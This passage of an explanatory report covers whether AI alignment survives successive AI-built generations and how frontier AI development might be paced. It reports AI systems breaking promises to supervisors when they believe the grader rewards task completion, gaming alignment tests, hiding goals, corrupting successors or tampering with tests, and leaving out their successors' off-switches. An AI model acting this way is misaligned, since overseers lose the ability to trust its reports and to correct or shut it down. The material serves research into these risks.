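| 99% | 82% | 95% | 98% |
| 95% | 36% | 80% | 91% |

Each figure is the chance that the system after the twentieth handover has the right intent. When handovers are 95% reliable, a 20% chance of repair helps almost as much as raising their reliability to 99%. But repair helps only if the flawed systems do no irreversible damage first.

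An AI with a hidden goal of its own could prevent that flaw from being repaired by training its successor to share the goal, or by tampering with the tests that would reveal it. Ord warns that a single unaligned AI could deliberately corrupt every later one. The flaw might also spread within a single generation. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* describes how one running copy could pass on a harmful ambition to others, for example through shared memory.

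Even the no-repair figures are too optimistic if stronger systems are harder to align. If the first handover has a 99% chance of success and that chance falls by one percentage point with each later handover, the intent has only about a 10% chance of surviving all twenty.

AI systems can also copy a flaw unintentionally. Suppose every generation uses the same alignment method, which has a 5% chance of being unsound and otherwise always works. All twenty handovers then succeed with probability 95%, compared with 36% if each had an independent 5% chance of failing. But the tests may fail together too. Ten independent tests that each miss a flaw half the time will all miss it in about one in 1,000 cases, but if they depend on the same false assumption, they could all miss it half the time. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* gives the example of ten papers that share one theory of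 how AI agents behave. Counting them as ten separate pieces of evidence would lead to far too much confidence.

An AI's intent may also be aligned to a greater or lesser degree. If each handover introduces a small random error, the errors partly cancel out, and the total after twenty handovers is typically about 4.5 times the size of one error. If the errors all push in the same direction, the total is 20 times the size of one error.

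### Does training preserve intent?

In reinforcement learning, an automatic grader scores a model's attempts, and training makes the high-scoring behaviour more common. The model could learn to do what people want, or to do whatever it predicts the grader will reward. Its behaviour looks the same in both cases as long as the grader rewards what people want.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found a way to tell the two apart by changing what a model believes. They trained two copies of the same model on invented documents. In one set, the grader rewarded finishing the task at any cost while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. In the other set, the preferences were reversed. The models were early and late versions of OpenAI's o3 from a training run without safety training. Each had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain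 tool, and then found that it couldn't finish a coding task without it. The table shows how often they broke the promise:

| Version of o3 | Believes the grader rewards finishing | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

By late in training, whether the model kept its promise depended largely on what it believed about the grader. A model like this would be a poor choice to align its successor, because it would aim for reviewers' approval whether or not its research was sound. Redwood Research compares the result to a Potemkin village.

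The tendency may also be hard to remove. When developers penalise a model for breaking promises, it may learn only that this grader penalises broken promises. It could then do well on alignment tests without sharing its developers' goals, and they wouldn't be able to tell from its scores.

The result may not apply to every model. The trend was stronger on some tests than on others, and the models tested, unlike those people use, had not been through safety training. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried the method on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. The effect may require more reinforcement learning than Olmo 3 received, or depend on how OpenAI trained o3.

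Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, proposes a theory of why such traits spread. Their framework measures the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. It predicts that more varied training, on the same computing budget, favours strategies that work in many settings. If a developer spreads the same number of attempts over 100 kinds of programming problem instead of one, a trick that works on only one kind gets about a hundredth of the practice, but guessing what the grader wants helps with every kind and so still gets practice every time. *Physics of RL*, an earlier toy model, similarly found that reward-seeking could take over even if it was very rare at first, provided the training was varied enough.

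Tests at the start of training can miss a rare trait that later becomes common. Suppose a trait appears in one answer in 1,000, and each round of training raises its odds by 10%. After 100 rounds, it will appear in 93% of answers.

Similar mathematics could help developers repair a model. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) predicts how behaviours will change during reinforcement learning from how common they are beforehand and how strongly the reward favours them. The model's developers then used filters and adjusted rewards to suppress unwanted behaviours, including unnecessary formatting. Anyone can see formatting, but a motive that the model hides would be much harder to measure, and so harder to predict.

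In September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had not met the company's standards in alignment tests, Reuters reported. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to its authorised tasks. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

The case shows that a newer model can be less well aligned even when an experienced company builds it, and that tests can catch this before release. Outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI then removed the cause or only the behaviour its tests detect. Passing the tests would also be limited evidence about later models. Apollo Research writes in *Apollo Update May 2026* (2026) that it has made evaluations its second priority, after the study of how scheming arises, because they can't show what the next generation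 of models will do. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic, writing as evhub (2025) in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, considers most current models pretty well aligned but remains very worried about future ones.

### What should one generation hand on?

One candidate is corrigibility, which means that a system lets people correct it or shut it down. With a corrigible system, people don't have to get everything else right the first time. But a system can be corrigible without making its successor corrigible. *Corrigibility*, a 2015 paper by Nate Soares and colleagues, examines an agent whose designers make being switched off as valuable to it as finishing its task. If each is worth 10 units, the agent has no reason to resist the switch, but also no reason to give its successor one. It will leave the switch out if adding one would reduce that value even slightly. Today's language models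 don't maximise a formula like this, so they may not behave the same way, but developers would still have to train and test for passing on corrigibility separately.

The main objection to corrigibility is that how well it protects people depends on who makes the corrections. Someone who wanted to seize power could use an obedient superintelligence to do it. And if people can no longer follow the work, the corrections will increasingly come from the previous generation of AI, so an obedient Agent N+1 would adopt Agent N's mistakes.

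Developers could instead pass on a written set of values. Anthropic trains Claude on a long document it calls a constitution. A system with good values might refuse a harmful order and behave well in situations nobody foresaw. Some evidence suggests that good behaviour can carry over to new situations, although it comes from training on examples instead of a constitution. OpenAI used reinforcement learning to reward traits such as truthfulness, fairness and openness to correction in realistic conversations. The models improved on more than 80% of over 50 tests of alignment and good behaviour, and the improvement persisted under adversarial pressure. But Højmark and colleagues' results are a reason for caution, because a model that had only become better at guessing what graders reward might improve in the same way.

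Written values have to be interpreted, and if each generation of AI grades the next one's answers, the interpretation can shift while the wording stays the same. A rule against manipulating people might at first be interpreted as forbidding flattery, and several generations later as forbidding only outright lies. No test would flag the change if the system grading it used the newer interpretation. Anthropic's constitution partly guards against this by telling Claude, for now, to put human oversight above its other values. People could then correct a bad interpretation if they noticed it.

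In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Yoshua Bengio and colleagues propose a "Scientist AI", an AI without goals that explains and predicts but doesn't act. Without goals, it would have no motive to corrupt its successor. One part would develop theories about the world from data, and another would use them to answer questions, giving a probability for each answer. The system could also serve as a guardrail for other AIs by estimating the chance that a proposed action would cause harm and blocking the action if that chance was too high.

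However, a good predictor is easy to turn into an agent. Someone could ask it which action is most likely to make a company rich, have a simple program carry out the answer, and repeat. Developers would also have a commercial reason to build agents, since customers pay for AI that gets work done. Bengio's proposal may be most useful as a guardrail on agents, because it then wouldn't have to replace them. The guardrail would still have to make accurate predictions about systems that might be more capable than it is.

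### Whose intent?

People may not agree on the "people's intent" discussed so far. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, their shorter account of the o3 study, Højmark and colleagues set the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional European law. Users, developers and the law can also conflict with one another in ordinary use. A user may want help with something the developer forbids, and a developer may want something that is bad for the public. If twenty generations of AI perfectly preserved the wishes of one company's executives, the engineers would have succeeded, but everyone else might have lost their say in the future.

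Developers can consult more people. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, had about 1,000 Americans propose and vote on principles for an AI, and Anthropic trained a model on the result. This shows that public input is practical, but it doesn't settle who should be asked, since most of the people a superintelligence would affect are not American.

People's values also change. If the British parliament of 1800 had written the values for such a sequence of machines, it would probably have seen no reason to let women vote. Fixing those values in the machines could have preserved that view indefinitely. If the machines had instead been built to obey, people could have changed it later, but only if the men in charge of corrections agreed. The tests between generations of machines would not have helped, because they would have measured how closely each machine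 followed the original intent, however few people had chosen it.

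## Can the transition be paced so that oversight keeps up?

Pacing AI means slowing its improvement enough for people to test and correct each system before it helps to build the next. It doesn't have to mean stopping development. Under the plan that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published in September 2026, companies would keep training models but take long enough to align and secure them, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had done so.

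Extra time is useful only if researchers can do something with it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argues that they had no good use for a pause in 2023, when an open letter called for one. The models of that time couldn't deceive people to any significant degree or act coherently in the world, so studying them for such dangers would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models misbehave in ways that researchers can learn from. Amodei thinks one or two more years of alignment work before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk.

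Amodei says he wants to slow down now because AI is playing a growing part in building AI, and because a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked another company, Hugging Face, in July. He worries that in 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over the entire internet.

### A wait between models

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlines legislation that would include a waiting period. After finishing a significantly more capable model, a company would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to improve future frontier models. A government agency could later lengthen the wait substantially.

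Suppose the wait is 75 days, the middle of that range, and each model needs help from the one before it:

| Time to train a model | Models finished in a year without a wait | Models finished in a year with a 75-day wait |
|---|---|---|
| Three months | 4 | 2 |
| Two weeks | 26 | 4 |

With three-month rounds, the company finishes a model on day 91, starts the next on day 166 and finishes it on day 257. The third isn't ready until the following year. With two-week rounds, the wait increases the length of each cycle from 14 days to 89. The rule therefore slows a company most when training is fast, which is also when people have the least time to check the results. It also sets a minimum time between generations, so at most five models could follow one another in a year, however fast training became.

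But the company can keep working during the wait by using older models. With two-week rounds, it could still finish 26 models in a year. At the start of each round, the six newest models would still be waiting, so the seventh newest would have to help instead. Evaluators would have 75 days to test each model, but they would be testing five or six at once.

For this reason, forecasters expect only a modest delay. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) estimates that a 14-day wait would delay ASI by 37 days. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. Lifland's estimate generously assumes that the wait applies to every small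 improvement, starting in January 2027.

Both estimates come from the AI Futures Project's takeoff model, which recently failed to predict how much AI would speed up research at Anthropic, so the exact figures aren't very reliable. But the reason for the short delay doesn't depend on the model's details. The agency would probably have to make the wait much longer to gain the one or two years that Amodei wants.

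Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment, and *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that the company could lengthen it over time. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the company also delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks. Amodei called this "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Lifland's model suggests that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because other research continued. But Anthropic wanted the time mainly to protect the model from theft and improve its alignment, and the delay could help with both even if it hardly changes when dangerous AI arrives.

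Evaluators inside a company could check whether it was observing a waiting period by comparing the date a model finished training with logs of who used it and for what. The purpose of the work would be harder to judge. Anthropic's rule covers only research meant to make future models more capable, so its safety researchers can use a new model immediately. This gives them a useful head start, but a tool they build for running experiments may help capability researchers just as much. A company could also avoid the wait by making many small upgrades, none of them "significantly" more capable than the last.

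### Limits on capability

Ord lists monthly limits on capability gains among the possible restrictions on self-improvement. These would cover gains from any source, whether chips, algorithms or AI researchers. They would be difficult to enforce because test scores are too imprecise to reveal a change of pace quickly. Capability also tends to jump when a new model is ready, so regulators would have to average over many months, and by then a company might be far ahead. The company could also concentrate on abilities that the tests didn't cover.

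Ord also lists enforced pauses at set levels of capability. Companies could move at any speed until a model reached a dangerous level, and would then have to stop until their safeguards caught up. Similarly, Amodei's final principle is that government should be able to block the training or deployment of models that pass certain thresholds without matching improvements in safety and security. Government agencies or the organisations they license would test the models, and evaluators with roughly the same access as employees would check that the safeguards worked as described.

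The companies' own thresholds have proved vague and hard to measure, and a legal threshold could have the same faults. Lifland expects disputes over whether a model is safe enough, because the science of risk assessment is too immature to settle them. Even so, he would rather give the government this power than trust companies to weigh the public's interests against their own. Amodei wants a well-defined administrative process to prevent arbitrary or secret decisions.

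### Limits on computing power

Lifland and his colleagues prefer to cap the computing power that companies use for AI research. Inspectors can check computing power, unlike capability, by counting chips and measuring how much electricity a data centre uses. But the same chips can switch between running experiments and answering customers' questions within a day, so inspectors would also need reliable records of what each chip was doing. A company might disguise research as customer use or rent chips elsewhere.

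In the economic models that Ord discusses,

AI research labour = computing power × efficiency

Halving the computing power available for AI halves the labour it can supply, but the next doubling of efficiency restores that labour. After ten doublings, the same chips supply about a thousand times as much. To hold AI labour constant, regulators would have to halve the cap on computing power each time efficiency doubled, and they would probably depend on the AI company to tell them when that had happened.

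A cap would still slow progress. In Forethought's model of a software intelligence explosion, multiplying research input by ten makes progress about four times faster (10^0.6). Cutting the chips for both AI researchers and experiments by 90% would therefore make a year's worth of progress take about four years. In theory, that would slow progress far more than a 60-day wait, though it is also a much harsher rule. But the cap wouldn't change r, the return to research, so if progress would have accelerated without the cap, it would still accelerate with it, only more slowly.

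Fixed thresholds for training runs weaken as algorithms improve. Suppose the law requires approval for any run above 10 units of computation, and training a dangerous model takes 100. If better algorithms cut the requirement threefold a year, as they have recently, a company could train the same model without approval after just over two years. If AI made algorithmic progress eight times faster, the company could do so after about three months.

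A rule based on computing power would work best if progress depends on ever more chips for experiments, as the sceptics argue. It would be weakest if software could improve rapidly on the chips companies already have, which is what most worries people who want to slow down.

### A ban until conditions are met

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* called for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until there was "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and "strong public buy-in". More than 71,000 people have signed it. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) names the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, the Duke and Duchess of Sussex, and Steve Bannon among the signatories.

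The statement describes superintelligence as AI that can significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. Nobody can tell before training whether a model will reach that level, so governments would have to set an enforceable limit earlier, perhaps by banning very large training runs. Inspectors could look for the data centres that such runs need.

Better algorithms would make a long ban harder to enforce. If the computation needed for a given result kept falling by two-thirds each year, a project that needs 100,000 chips today would need fewer than two after ten years. A ban would presumably slow the research behind that trend, but it might have to forbid some of it outright, and inspectors would find research much harder to detect than a data centre.

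It is also unclear who would decide whether scientists had reached a consensus. If scientists can learn to control superintelligence only by studying systems close to it, the ban might prevent them from ever meeting its condition. Supporters can answer that people shouldn't build something until they can show it is safe, however long that takes.

### Why companies don't want to slow down alone

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the leading developers to players in the prisoner's dilemma. The companies might all prefer that everyone slow down, but each gains by going faster, whatever its rivals do.

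Employees at those companies made a similar point in July in an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". They wrote that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone, and that the world lacks the tools to slow the whole field. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* reports that 1,224 people had signed within about a day, including Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Early signatories made up almost 10% of Anthropic's staff, about 3% of OpenAI's and about 2% of Google DeepMind's. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter.

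A September paper by Chan and colleagues, including Hinton and Pachocki, argues that governments should prepare early, because if full automation of research compressed years of progress into months, there would be little time to invent a way of slowing down. Olson (2026), in *AI pioneers warn of an "intelligence explosion"*, reports that the researchers want governments to be able to see how far companies have automated their research, and to pause or slow it. They also suggest mandatory incident reports and independent evaluators. They consider an intelligence explosion far from certain, but warn that once one begins, "the window for action may close".

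Amodei's September plan tries to solve the problem in three steps, which need not happen strictly in order:

- **Embedded evaluators.** Each company gives an outside team, such as METR, the kind of access its employees have. Bank supervisors sometimes work inside banks in a similar way.
- **Agreement among democracies.** Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and limits on unchecked progress.
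- **Global agreement.** Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones, despite the difficulty of checking compliance.

Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators. If its rivals did the same, each company could have some confidence that the others were keeping their promises. A formal agreement to slow down would be harder, because competition law restricts what rivals may agree to. Amodei accepts that some forms of coordination would need government support.

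Embedded evaluators couldn't detect a secret project in another country. The Council on Foreign Relations notes that Anthropic says a meaningful slowdown would need agreement among several well-funded developers in more than one country. In June, according to SiliconANGLE (2026), the company said it would help build the systems that a credible slowdown would require.

The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa told Scientific American that there was "zero chance" of a slowdown, partly because Elon Musk would never agree to one. Musk has since backed Amodei's September call, as have Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. This weakens Giansiracusa's prediction only a little, because a company gives up much less by voicing support than by delaying.

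### Regulatory capture and delayed benefits

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios's *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). The charge is that an established company wants rules that suit it and burden its competitors. The charge has some merit, because a company with thousands of employees can more easily afford audits, risk assessments and resident evaluators than a new one. Anthropic had also begun selling shares to the public less than two weeks before the essay appeared.

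The waiting period is harder to explain this way, because it would fall mainly on the companies with the strongest models, including Anthropic, and give their rivals time to catch up. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, also quotes Amodei as wanting states to remain free to pass stricter laws in most areas, and companies to remain liable for harm even if they comply with the new rules. Someone trying to protect a company from competition and lawsuits would probably not ask for either.

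Slowing down would also delay the benefits of AI. Amodei thinks AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years. His father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. About 60 million people die each year. If advanced AI would prevent a tenth of those deaths, a four-month delay would lead to about two million more deaths. The delay would still save lives on average if it lowered the chance of human extinction by more than about one in 4,000.

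The comparison therefore depends mostly on whether the extra months would reduce the risk at all. They might not if companies used them to make their models more capable.

### China, and critics who want a halt

A delay would also use up some of America's lead over China. If the lead were six months, a four-month delay would leave two. Amodei opposes a pause partly for this reason, arguing that authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first. He also thinks the United States is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions, and he wants to preserve that lead by restricting China's access to advanced chips.

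Lifland draws a different conclusion from the United States' limited lead. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress, far longer than any lead the country has, so an international agreement is probably necessary. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, to gain time and to show China that the United States was serious, then negotiate. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, he would resume development as slowly as possible without losing the race.

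Lifland and Amodei disagree mainly about how long the safety work would take. American rules and export controls might provide one or two years for it, but almost certainly not ten.

Other critics think AI development needs to stop, not just slow down. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares it to driving at 90 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He had taken Amodei's September plan to mean slowing to 50 km/h when the driver needed to stop. After reading about the 14-day wait, he revised the figure to 85 km/h. He assumes, for the sake of argument, that rapid self-improvement goes through six more generations of Claude, in which case the waits would total only 84 days.

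Nate Soares objects even to the tone of the employees' letter. He writes that experts disagree over whether AI has a 2–20% chance of destroying civilisation or a 90% one, and that the authorities would immediately close a bridge if engineers disagreed this way about its safety. This is a good argument against building superintelligence soon, but it leaves open how to make every developer stop, which is harder than closing a bridge with one owner under one government.

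### Government action by December 2026

None of the US government's main measures as of early December limited how fast a company could improve its models. An executive order in June called for a voluntary framework under which companies would give the government access to their strongest models up to 30 days before release. The order is explicitly not intended to create a licensing requirement.

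The government has nevertheless held up releases. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic suspended its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and that OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6. These cases show that the government can act quickly against a particular model. But LawAI criticises the controls on Fable as a hurried use of powers designed for other purposes that gave the company no due process.

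On 29 September, Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that it commits the companies to internal controls, audits and oversight by their boards. The accord is voluntary, and *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The White House is considering giving it legal force, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*.

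In July, six members of Congress from both parties introduced the FRONTIER Act, a bill on federal oversight and independent evaluation of advanced AI. California, New York and Illinois already have safety laws for such systems. The lawmakers behind those laws also asked AI companies for an independently verified agreement to pace development until safety research catches up, according to the California State Senate's *Lawmakers Behind State AI Safety Laws Call For Industry-Wide AI Safety Pact*.

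In his November essay, Amodei credits the White House with steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. A hotline could help the two governments respond to an accident, but it wouldn't let either check how fast the other was developing AI.
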